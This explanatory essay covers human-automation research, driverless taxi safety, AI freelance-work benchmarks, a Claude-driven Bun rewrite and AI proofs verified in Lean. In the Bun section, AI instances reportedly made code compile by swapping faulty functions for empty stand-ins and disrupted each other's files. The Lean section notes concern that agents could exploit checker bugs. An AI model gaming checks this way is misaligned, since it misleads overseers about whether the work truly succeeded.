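It also shows how tau can make a small effect look large. Manzey and colleagues called the signs of a disadvantage "weak". The three aided groups form three pairs, of which two are in the order that the lumberjack effect predicts and one is tied. With the correction for ties, tau is −2/√(3 × 2), or −.816, the value in the meta-analysis. Tau would have been the same if the third group had let the oxygen run out, because it depends on the order of the groups and not the distance between them.

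The students also met one fault that the aids diagnosed wrongly. Among students using the first aid, 43% followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 50% using the second and 36% using the third. These differences were not significant. Only one of the 14 students working by hand misdiagnosed the same fault. Automating the diagnosis therefore led to more errors, but automating later stages as well did not significantly increase them. In the icing experiment, by contrast, wrong advice did more harm when it included a recommendation.

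When automation breaks down, people know that they have to take over and the difficulty is in doing the work, but when it is wrong, they first have to notice the error. Onnasch and colleagues' measure of performance after a failure covered only complete breakdowns. They counted mistakes such as following a wrong diagnosis under situation awareness, so the sharp boundary they reported is a finding about complete breakdowns.

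### When a higher degree is worth the risk

Even a well-established trade-off would not settle which degree to choose, because that depends on how large the gains and losses are and how often failures occur. Suppose that a less automated aid gains 5 units each time it works and loses 20 each time it fails, while a more automated one gains 8 and loses 200. If both fail in a share p of cases, their average values per case are

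less automated: 5(1 − p) − 20p = 5 − 25p

more automated: 8(1 − p) − 200p = 8 − 208p.

The two aids are equally good when 183p = 3, which means a failure rate p of about 1.6%. If failures occur in 1% of cases, the more automated aid is better, yielding 5.92 units compared with 4.75 for the simpler aid. At 3% it is worse, yielding 1.76 compared with 4.25. At 5% it does net harm, while the simpler aid still yields 3.75.

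The figures are invented, but they show what a designer would need to know. The threshold depends on how much is lost when an aid fails. If better displays or regular practice by hand halved the larger loss to 100, the threshold would rise to about 3.6%. The two aids may also fail at different rates. If the more automated one failed in 1% of cases and the simpler one in 2%, the more automated one would again be the better choice. Rankings don't provide any of these quantities, so the meta-analysis can suggest that a trade-off exists but not where a particular system falls on it.

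The rate of a rare failure is also hard to estimate. In this example, the choice would depend on whether the aid's true failure rate is above or below 1.6%, and an aid that has worked 50 times in a row could easily be on either side.

### The nuclear simulator study

Most of the 18 experiments used students doing simplified tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the same predictions with licensed operating crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of the prediction. The researchers found no effect on workload or on performance after a failure.

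The data came from a 2002 experiment at the Halden Reactor Project, a research programme based in Norway. Eight crews worked with a computerised system that guided them through operating procedures, at four degrees of automation. In each scenario they tested the plant's pressure relief system, and one relief valve stuck open. The procedure system could not continue because the conditions for its next step were not met. The crew had to close a second valve to block the leak. Later, a further disturbance and then an automatic reactor shutdown exposed the same stuck valve again, so the crew had to remember it while dealing with other problems.

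Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues raised five objections in their 2020 reply, *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. The most important was that the valve that failed was part of the plant, while the procedure system, whose degree of automation the experiment varied, kept working. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the aid itself disappears or gives wrong advice. A fault-management aid that keeps working might well help more when it does more of the job.

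They also objected to the measure of situation awareness. After each scenario, operators rated how important various readings, such as pressures and temperatures, had been, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of experts. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that the stuck valve had recurred throughout the scenario, so operators were not tested on an isolated event that they might have forgotten. They added that the 2014 meta-analysis had itself included many indirect measures of awareness. Their complaint about a double standard is fair, but ratings of importance still do not measure what operators knew about the plant at the time.

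Operators in the experiment reported more difficulty carrying out the procedures when automation was higher. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) themselves counted these ratings as support for the lumberjack model, but Wickens and colleagues objected that the ratings deserved more weight. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that operators may simply have disliked unfamiliar automation. Either reading is possible, since people can find a system awkward and still perform as well with it.

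Eight crews may also have been too few to reveal a difference. In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning kept their sceptical conclusion after adding two scenarios from the same series of experiments. This gave them a 94% chance of detecting the effect they were looking for, but they still found no significant effect on response time (p = .78) or task performance (p = .70). That answers the objection well, at least for effects of the size they assumed. They had no comparable answer to the last objection, which was that the study had not measured routine performance and so could not show whether gains in normal operation came with losses after a failure.

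Mica Endsley, whose work on situation awareness informs much of this research, joined the dispute in 2024. Endsley thought the stuck valve was a realistic test, since many accidents begin with something the automation cannot handle, but agreed with the other four objections. Endsley added that crews who had seen one stuck valve would expect another, that working through a checklist is less likely to make people lose track than continuous control, and that a clear display might have protected them. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the crews varied a good deal in whether and when they found the solution, which would be odd if they had all been expecting the problem.

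Endsley also argued that the lumberjack effect is probabilistic, so a few studies without it do not refute it, and pointed to a list of 26 automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents. By Endsley's count, 58% of them involved people who had lost track of what was happening. The list is strong evidence that this happens to professionals outside the laboratory, but weaker evidence about the degree of automation, because it contains only cases that went wrong and does not compare more automated aircraft with less automated ones. If displays, training, competing tasks and the type of control can each cancel the effect, a designer needs a model that includes them. Jamieson and Skraaning had similarly said that defenders of the model should either demonstrate it in realistic conditions or revise it.

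### Other evidence from realistic work

Jamieson and Skraaning also based their case on another test of the same kind of procedure system, in a French simulator. More automation made routine work more efficient and had no effect on situation awareness, workload or performance after a failure. The efficiency gain fits the lumberjack prediction, but the lack of effect after a failure does not. However, the participants worked alone and did not have to use the system. Jamieson and Skraaning listed them as licensed operators in their comparison of studies, but described most of them as engineers elsewhere in the same presentation.

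They also reviewed a 2009 experiment in which automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power while operators dealt with system failures. They searched the performance data, recordings and interviews for moments when operators had lost track of what was happening, and had experts examine the 17 probable cases they found. They concluded that the expected deterioration had not occurred.

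A more basic difficulty arose with a 1998 experiment, for which experts had sorted six realistic scenarios into high and low automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to check the sorting by measuring how many automatic controllers, safety limits and programs were active, for how long, and how often operators had intervened manually. Different ways of combining these measures ranked the scenarios differently and could justify almost any classification. The laboratory studies avoid this problem by changing one aid while keeping the task fixed, but in a working plant the automation and the task change together. In an exchange with another researcher, Jamieson and Skraaning said they would rather help designers through prototypes and realistic experiments than through models whose predictions they doubted.

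A 2015 rail signalling experiment by Balfe, Sharples and Wilson gave results more favourable to high automation. It compared three arrangements: signallers routed every train themselves, the system sent trains along preset paths, or an automatic agent set routes from the timetable. Signallers reported less workload as automation increased, in normal running and during disruption, and performance varied least between people at the highest level. The researchers called this a strong case for automation, though they thought the middle arrangement could bring much of the benefit more cheaply.

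The disruption affected the railway, but the automatic agent kept working, as the automation did in the nuclear study. Both studies suggest that professionals can cope with trouble in the process at least as well with more automation, as long as it stays available. Neither shows how they would cope if they lost it at a busy moment.

### What counts as a failure of automation?

The argument about the stuck valve led Skraaning and Jamieson to ask what researchers mean by automation failure. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), they argued that definitions can be too narrow or too broad to explain how people perform. Narrow definitions cover only automation that breaks or shuts down, while broad ones cover anything the automation does that its users did not expect. They proposed separate categories for elementary failures, systemic failures and breakdowns in interaction. Elementary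 failures include lost power and faulty logic. Systemic failures include automation that works as designed in conditions it was not designed for. Breakdowns in interaction include a change of mode that the operator cannot see.

Fifteen commentaries followed. Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, offered a complementary classification and argued that losing the automation's support is what matters to operators, whatever the technical cause. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, called for a wider frame that includes all the people and machines involved. Mumaw, in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024), argued that human-factors specialists should concentrate on how displays show what the automation is doing, because automation can perform as designed and still contribute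 to an accident.

How failure is defined changes what the evidence means. The 2014 meta-analysis defines it as the automation breaking down completely and people resuming the task by hand. By that definition, Wickens and colleagues are right that the nuclear study did not test the prediction. But the same definition limits what designers can learn from the meta-analysis. If many accidents begin while the automation is still running, a result about automation that has stopped covers only part of the danger. Kanaan and Donmez found a similar gap in research on automated driving. Of the 93 studies they could place in Skraaning and Jamieson's categories, only two involved systemic failures.

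### Stages and AI systems

None of the 18 experiments used a generative AI model. Such models are hard to place in a scheme in which the designer fixes the degree of automation in advance, because the user can change it with each request. A programmer can ask a coding assistant to find the relevant files, explain a bug, propose a repair or carry it out, and these requests correspond to the four stages. The Defense Science Board's point about functions passing between human and machine during a mission also applies within a single conversation.

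Language models can also keep running while giving wrong answers, so the evidence on wrong advice is more relevant to them than the evidence on breakdowns. The 2025 experiment with nurses and nursing students partly tests whether the stage matters when the advice is wrong. The AI did not recommend a treatment, so it stayed within the first two stages, but its misleading predictions still impaired participants' judgement. The students in Manzey and colleagues' study likewise followed wrong diagnoses from an aid that only diagnosed.

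If a hospital lets an AI system diagnose but not prescribe, its doctors keep the authority to choose treatments and may stay in practice at doing so. The hospital gets much less protection against a wrong diagnosis, because the doctors start from the AI's diagnosis when they choose a treatment. To find out how much protection remains, an experimenter would have to give doctors the same wrong diagnosis with and without a recommended treatment. The experimenter would also have to give the diagnosis alone, both before and after doctors had formed their own view.

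## When can a machine take over a whole task?

The aids in the icing and life-support experiments did part of a task and left the rest to a person. Other machines now do the whole task. Driverless taxis carry passengers through cities, and language models turn a client's brief into a finished advertisement. No operator has to judge the machine's advice partway through and risk following a wrong diagnosis, but the machine's mistakes stand unless someone notices them in the finished result.

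The case that a machine's output can substitute for a person's is strongest for task work. The best evidence comes from driving, freelance projects and software, though people still do some work before, after or around the task in all three.

### Driving without a driver

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several US cities. It analysed more than 270 million driverless miles in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco up to the end of June 2026. Its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes, regardless of fault, than human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same areas. The human figure is based on a benchmark crash rate for surface streets.

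The 82% reduction amounts to 841 crashes. The cars were in about 185 crashes, or one for every 1.5 million miles. At the human rate they would have been in about 1,025, or one for every 265,000 miles. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, the reduction was 95%, or 55 crashes, which leaves about three. Three more would have lowered the reduction to about 90%, so the 95% figure is much less certain than the 82%.

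An outside study also found that the cars crashed less often than human drivers, though by a smaller margin. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same places and years. Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile overall but a higher rate than human drivers in Austin, so a good average does not mean the machine does better everywhere. The two studies cover different years and count different crashes, so the gap between 68% and 82% does not show that either is wrong.

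The cars also drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). The record is therefore strong evidence that a machine can replace drivers on those roads, but weaker evidence that it can replace drivers in general.

Waymo's cars still depend on people who map the streets, clean and charge the cars, and advise a car remotely when it cannot work out how to proceed. Crash rates don't measure how many people this takes. The crash record could be the same if each car needed its own remote adviser, which would move the driver's job to an office, or if one adviser could look after a hundred cars, which would remove most of the job. Enough advisers for an average day could also be too few when a road closure or power outage leaves many cars needing help at once.

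### Freelance projects

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests a much wider range of work, including product animations, architectural drawings, audio editing and data analysis. It uses 240 projects that professionals had already completed, mostly for clients on the freelance platform Upwork. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the average was 28.9 hours and $633.

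An AI agent receives the brief and the input files and produces its own version. Three people then compare this with the professional's version and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

The judges agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but they could have agreed this often without judging well, because almost all the early work failed. Two judges who each passed 3% of projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues also audited every AI result that the judges had passed, which is better protection against an inflated score.

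The best agent in October 2025, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects, cheap ones that made up only 1.2% of the total price. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% for the model it is named after, about twice the score of the next best model in its table.

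More time, software and feedback explain part of the early rise. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) notes that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By July, agents had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional applications. A second agent also criticised each result, and the first revised it until the second accepted it or the money ran out.

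Checking the work has been harder to automate than doing it. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and calibrated it on earlier models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% passed by people, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive bathroom picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and had no surface textures. A judge has to inspect the 3D file to catch this.

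The human judges took 11.4 minutes each on average, so three of them spent about 34 minutes on a project. This allows a rough estimate of the labour that remains. Suppose that a firm has 100 average projects, gives them all to an AI agent, has three people check each result, and hires professionals to redo the failures from scratch:

| Automation rate | Checking | Redoing failures | Total | Saving on 2,890 hours |
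|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 57 hours | 2,818 hours | 2,875 hours | 0.5% |
| 41.3% | 57 hours | 1,696 hours | 1,753 hours | 39% |

The estimate assumes that the agent fails as often on short projects as on long ones, which is roughly what the Center for AI Safety found in July. Repairing a failed result might take less time than starting again. On the other hand, the judges could compare the agent's work with a professional's version, which a real client would not have.

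The estimate also leaves out the time needed to find out what the client wants. Mazeika and colleagues made sure every brief was complete, and they excluded projects that required talking to a client or working in a team. Brand and Burnham therefore expect that even systems with very high scores would change professions without fully automating them. Workers would spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking.

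### Translating a large program

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how Jarred Sumner used Claude to translate an entire program from one programming language to another in 11 days in May 2026. Sumner created the program, Bun, which runs JavaScript outside a web browser and has more than 22 million downloads a month. Its code was about 535,000 lines of Zig, a language where programmers must release memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so had caused many of Bun's leaks and crashes. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes before the program can run. Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in 2025.

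The work went in stages:

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide.
2. Claude translated three files as a trial, then all 1,448. For each file, one instance of the model wrote the Rust, two others looked for faults and another made the corrections.
3. Up to 64 instances at a time fixed about 16,000 compiler errors.
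4. Claude ran Bun's existing tests and fixed the failures until every test passed on all six platforms.

The model's work cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

For most of the 11 days, Sumner read the output and changed the instructions when something went wrong. Early on, instances disrupted one another's work by running commands that set aside or discarded changes in their shared files. Later, some got the code to compile by replacing faulty functions with empty stand-ins. Sumner also compared much of the old and new code by eye, confirmed that the tests were really running, and decided when to merge the new version. Eleven days is less than 2% of the roughly 700 working days in three engineer-years.

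That count leaves out work after the merge, including fixing security findings and reviewing about 15 corrections from automatic bug-hunting. It also leaves out the tests, which the team had built up before the port began. The tests make more than a million checks, and because they were written in a third language, the team could run them on the Rust version without changing them. A team without such tests would have had to write them or check the program in some other way.

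Even a million checks missed some errors. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, things that worked before the port and broke after it, all of which are now fixed. One came from a line that looks almost the same in both languages. In Zig, the line checks a condition and also updates a list of files. Rust drops the equivalent line from the version that users receive, so the list was updated only in the version that developers use for debugging.

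Little changed for most users, so this case comes close to substitution without side effects, at least from their side. Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code has run on the Rust version since June, and Willison (2026) confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust files inside an installed copy. Sumner reports that Claude Code started 10% faster on Linux and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed".

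### Reliability over many steps

A long task can fail even when the machine is good at every part of it. If a task has n steps, each succeeds with probability p, the steps are independent and all of them must be right, then

P(whole task succeeds) = pⁿ.

If a machine gets each step right 98% of the time, it will complete a 50-step task without error only 36% of the time. A check after each step that catches and corrects nine errors in ten would cut the failure rate per step from 2% to 0.2% and raise the success rate for the whole task to about 90%. With that check, the task could grow to 500 steps before the machine's chance of success fell to about 37%.

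Another remedy is to retry the whole task, provided that a reliable test at the end shows whether it succeeded and a failed attempt does no harm. A machine with a 36% chance of success on each attempt needs fewer than three attempts on average, and has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in five. These figures assume that the attempts are independent, but a machine may make the same mistake every time.

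*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how often that happens, using a benchmark of 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. The researchers put every question to 18 models six times, then used the results to calculate how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, which means 16 correct answers in a row.

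The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but on average they got all 16 answers right in only 85.8% of families. Small differences between models on a single try became large when all 16 answers had to be right. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on this stricter measure.

If all the answers had been independent, the five best models would have given 16 right answers in a row only about 60% of the time. They did better because their errors were concentrated in particular questions, but this also made retrying much less useful. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on one try, and its chance of at least one right answer in four tries was 97.9%.

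Errors on different questions were much closer to independent. A model that failed one question was only slightly more likely to fail another in the same family. The formula for many steps is therefore a reasonable guide when the steps differ, but the calculation for starting again is too optimistic.

A second model used as a checker may miss the first one's errors, because in these results different models tended to fail the same question within a family. Rewording the question helps somewhat. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tested four older models and found that, in 11 of 12 comparisons, rewording a question changed whether the answer was correct more often than repeating the question did.

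People and models make different mistakes. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, and did well on counting objects and reading text in pictures, where models were weak. Across 19 kinds of question, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64. A person may therefore be a useful check on a model without being more accurate overall. Individuals answered 90.8% of the original questions in the final set correctly, even though Kelly and colleagues had kept only those that at least three of four people solved.

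The researchers chose questions that at least one model had already failed, so the percentages don't measure everyday error rates. The researchers also tested single answers given without tools. An agent that can run programs may avoid some of these errors.

### Conditions that favour substitution

Four features of a task seem to make it easier to hand over: a bounded setting, a result that someone can check, errors that someone can undo, and few ties to other people's work. The three cases have them to different degrees:

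| | Driverless taxi | Freelance project | Bun port |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded setting | Urban roads mapped in advance | One brief with all the files | An existing program to reproduce |
| Checkable result | Crashes are easy to count, but only afterwards | A person has to open and inspect the files | More than a million automatic checks |
| Errors can be undone | A crash cannot | Yes, before the client uses the work | Yes, before release and usually after it |
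| Ties to others' work | Other road users, all the time | Few, because the researchers excluded the rest | Few, because the program was meant to behave as before |

A task doesn't need all four. Driving lacks the third and largely lacks the fourth, and Waymo's cars still have fewer injury crashes than human drivers. But a machine whose errors are permanent has to be reliable before anyone depends on it. The Bun port could begin with code that did not work at all, because nobody used it until it had passed the tests. Checking the work and undoing errors can make up for a high error rate, but only if both are possible. A test that detects a crash afterwards doesn't protect the passenger, and a draft that is easy to correct is still dangerous if nobody can tell that it is wrong.

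Longer tasks also involve more contact with other people's work. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains why rewrites by hand usually overrun. Colleagues keep adding features to the old version, the new version needs them too, and a nine-month estimate can turn into more than two years. Claude's rewrite took 11 days, which left little time for the old version to change, so it required less coordination than the same rewrite by people would have.

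The four conditions are inferred from cases that also differ in many other ways. None of the studies changed one condition while keeping the task the same. The Remote Labor Index cannot test the last condition because it has no projects that involve working closely with a client or a team. A useful experiment would give the same agent the same projects, but with an incomplete brief and a client who answers questions, and measure how much the automation rate falls.

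### A formal rule for handing over a task

Economists have tried to state exactly when an organisation should give a task to AI. Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, model a hierarchy in which a person or an AI system could do a given task. Moving the task to the AI system lowers the organisation's cost if and only if

C(AI) + λR(AI) < C(person) + λR(person).

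C is the cost of having that person or system do the task, R is the associated risk, and λ converts that risk into money, based on how averse the organisation is to risk. The AI system's cost includes the cost of running it and a share of its training cost, which is spread over all the places that use it. Its risk combines unreliable output, breaches of regulations and damage to reputation. An AI system that is cheaper to run can therefore be the wrong choice if its failures would be costly enough.

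In the basic version of the model, the candidate with the lowest total cost does the whole task. Sharing the task makes sense only if candidates tie or a rule requires a human to do part of it. This follows from the assumption that cost rises in proportion to each candidate's share of the task. Banerjee and colleagues note that interactions between the shares could make a mixture the best choice.

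The rule does not count effects on other tasks. Banerjee and colleagues describe it as "independent of the rest of the organization", and in their model the total cost is the sum of the costs of separate tasks. They take each task as given and do not model how one step affects the next. Function allocation by Fitts's list relies on the same assumption, but it compares abilities instead of prices.

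Their definition of cost is broad enough to include supervision and coordination, so an organisation could add the side effects to C. But it would first have to find out what they are, and they would depend on who does the neighbouring tasks. The comparison would then no longer be independent of the rest of the organisation. It is clearer to give these indirect costs their own term, E:

C(AI) + λR(AI) + E(AI) < C(person) + λR(person) + E(person).

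In the veterans' hospitals, E for the bar-code software would include the pharmacists' extra work on unusual orders. E can also favour the machine. To translate Bun by hand, Sumner's team would have had to stop fixing bugs and adding features for about a year, which Sumner says they would never have done. That pause was the largest side effect in their case, and they avoided it by giving the task to a machine.

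## Can a machine take over the reasoning?

The agents in the Remote Labor Index started from a complete brief, and Banerjee and colleagues' rule takes an organisation's tasks as given, so in both cases someone had already worked out what needed doing. Working that out is also reasoning, and machines have a much weaker record on it than on answering questions someone else has asked.

A question is well posed if it has a definite answer and people agree on how to recognise that answer. "Is this number prime?" is well posed, but "Is something wrong with this patient?" is less so, because the nurse first has to notice a reason to ask it.

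### Noticing and framing a problem

Gary Klein, Brian Moon and Robert Hoffman, who study how experts think at work, call this less tidy kind of reasoning sensemaking. In *Making Sense of Sensemaking* (2006), they describe it as the effort to understand a situation well enough to anticipate what will happen and act. In their data-frame model, people interpret events through a frame, such as a story, a map or a plan that connects them. Data suggest a frame, which then determines what counts as data.

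Take the surgical patient who is sweating and trying to get out of bed. The nurse might start with the frame that the patient is in pain, which makes the time of the last painkiller relevant. From there, the nurse could do several things:

- Elaborate the frame, by asking where it hurts.
- Question it, because a painkiller given an hour ago has made no difference.
- Preserve it by explaining that fact away, perhaps because this patient usually needs high doses.
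- Compare it with another frame, such as infection, by looking for a sign that fits only one of them.
- Replace it, after which an unremarkable reading from the morning may become important.

Preserving a frame is often sensible, since many odd readings mean nothing. It can also go badly wrong, as it did for the crew of the Royal Majesty, who trusted the position on their chart for more than a day. A program that ranks diagnoses from temperature and blood results runs after someone has decided that those results matter. But Klein and colleagues built their model to describe people, so it doesn't set a limit on what machines can do.

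### The record on well-posed questions

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026, produced with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread. It is equivalent to the claim that a standard formula for estimating how many primes lie below a number x is never off by more than a constant times √x · log x. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge recalls starting in a simpler area of mathematics and steering the work towards one where two ideas could seemingly be combined. Claude made an important suggestion near the end, but a person still did some of the framing.

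Three days later, as Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, recounts, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of another famous conjecture, VP ≠ VNP. It compares two quantities that one can compute from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, they are

determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc.

For an n × n table, each is a sum of n! products, and they differ only in the signs. The determinant has a shortcut that takes a few thousand steps for a 20 × 20 table. The best known method for the permanent takes roughly 2ⁿ steps, or about a million. Leslie Valiant conjectured in the late 1970s that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that Anthropic's proof puts the number of additions and multiplications at no less than

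2^(c(log n)^(4/3)), for some constant c above zero.

A polynomial nᵏ equals 2^(k log n). However large k is, (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows k log n, so no polynomial number of steps is enough.

Machines also do well on the less famous calculations that physicists do in an ordinary week. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems collected from specialists, most of which a world expert could solve in about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, with web search and the ability to run programs but no hints, got 49 final answers right at an average cost of $2.33. The other four agents got 46, 34, 27 and 21. Each agent attempted the set only once, so small differences between their scores mean little.

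Astra failed only one problem, perhaps the least well-posed in the set. The task was to find an equation that would generate a given curve, and the intended solution depended on a loose reading of the question. None of the five agents solved it.

Some of the other agents' errors look like failures to question the assumptions they started from. One problem required adapting a published calculation from five dimensions to four, but two agents used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged. Claude Opus 5.5 took its starting data from a relevant paper even though the question specified different data.

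People had also made the problems well posed before the agents saw them. One contributor asked for the rate at which axions, a type of hypothetical particle, turn into light inside a solid. The organisers added specific masses, a speed and a refractive index, and asked for two numbers that a computer could grade.

### How a proof checker removes the need for trust

The Riemann proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing mathematics so that a computer can check it. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does this checking. It checks a proof the same way whether a professor, a language model or a random search produced it.

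People still have to make sure that they are using the checker properly. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean, set out four questions to ask in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Eight days after Buzzard's post, Alpöge released the Riemann proof, and volunteers answered all four within about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives the results:

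1. *Does the formal statement match the intended theorem?* The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
2. *Does the code compile?* Dozens of people compiled it without errors.
3. *Does it prove that statement?* Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code was exactly the one in Mathlib.
4. *Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in Lean?* Several checkers accepted it, including some that outsiders had written in other programming languages. Two of the checkers come with a proof that they cannot accept a false proof.

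*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independently written checker accepted the whole proof in less than 28 minutes.

The extra checkers guard against AI agents exploiting a bug in a checker instead of proving the theorem, a problem that became more pressing in 2026. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports that AI models had become very good at finding bugs, including several in Lean's kernel and other checkers, and that some people worried an agent might exploit one. Breitner, who created one of the two checkers with a proof of their own, had not seen an agent try this without being asked.

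A good check can make even an unreliable reasoner useful. Suppose that a share p of a machine's attempts are right, and that a check passes every right attempt and a share f of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is then

p / (p + f(1 − p)).

If 5% of attempts are right and the check passes one wrong attempt in ten, only 34% of accepted answers are right. If the check passes one wrong attempt in a thousand, 98% are right. A proof checker passes almost no wrong attempts, so a machine can fail thousands of times before it succeeds and people can still rely on the result. A more accurate reasoner needs a less strict check. If 98% of attempts are right, 99.8% of accepted answers are right even when the check passes one wrong attempt in ten.

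### What the checker leaves to people

A checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement matches what its author meant. Buzzard gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, written in Lean as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. This claim is false, though it looks right, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement.

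Nobody could prove that version, so the mistake would be noticed. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous, because it can pass every check. Buzzard looked at the mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that the code did. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the same paper.

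Reading the formal statement can itself take a lot of work. The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case because Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had already written a formal statement of it. A draft statement of the Hodge conjecture needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib lacks. An AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who had carefully checked the most intricate of them. He thinks the best evidence by far that the definitions are right is that the theorem turned out to be provable.

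So people no longer need to follow the proof, only to make sure that it proves the intended theorem. Mathematicians have mostly done that work already for old problems. In a new field, where nobody has agreed on the definitions, it may be most of the reasoning left for people to do.

### Reasoning without a checker

Most reasoning outside mathematics has no equivalent of Lean's kernel. A doctor can't check a diagnosis with a formal proof, and often has to choose a treatment before the patient's progress shows whether the diagnosis was right. Even in mathematics, three of the October papers that came without Lean code have been retracted because of a sign error. In TheoPhysEval, one agent made a sign error early in a set of linked problems and carried it through the rest.

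A machine's answer is usually checked against an expert's, which can also be wrong. Chandra and colleagues at first marked Astra wrong on several more problems, but the experts then found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answers to those problems were all correct. The experts rechecked their work because Astra had disagreed with them. If Astra and an expert had made the same mistake, the answer would still count as correct, and some of the experts had used AI tools to solve their problems.

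Machines can also help check reasoning. *No. 035* (Torres, 2026), an issue of a newsletter on AI in science, describes a 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written by humans, that went online on 20 November. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it. This is a kind of noticing, though the readers had presumably told the models to look for faults.

### Open-ended work

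Chandra and colleagues point out that a calculation with a definite answer comes late in physics research. Someone first has to construct a theory, ask the right questions about it and turn those questions into calculations. If a calculation proves too hard, a good researcher finds an easier one that is just as interesting. In their experience, agents are poor at changing direction like this, and when asked for new problems, agents dwell on details that a person might find dull. The researchers could not quantify these impressions and acknowledge that others may have had different experiences.

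Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tried to measure how well models do less tidy work by giving them tasks from its own staff's jobs. An October 2026 round had 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded the results by the standards it applies to its employees, whereas most benchmarks use questions that a computer can mark.

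*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports results for six models, which Epoch graded by hand. None met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level Epoch would expect of a contractor on one task, analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

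A score of 82% doesn't mean a model could do 82% of the job, because an article can meet most of the requirements and still miss the main finding, and then someone has to go back to the data. On the research tasks, the models had trouble picking out the key findings, reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. In terms of the data-frame model, they adopted a familiar frame early, rarely questioned it and had trouble identifying which data mattered within it. The match is loose, since Epoch wasn't testing the data-frame model, but these weaknesses resemble what the physicists described.

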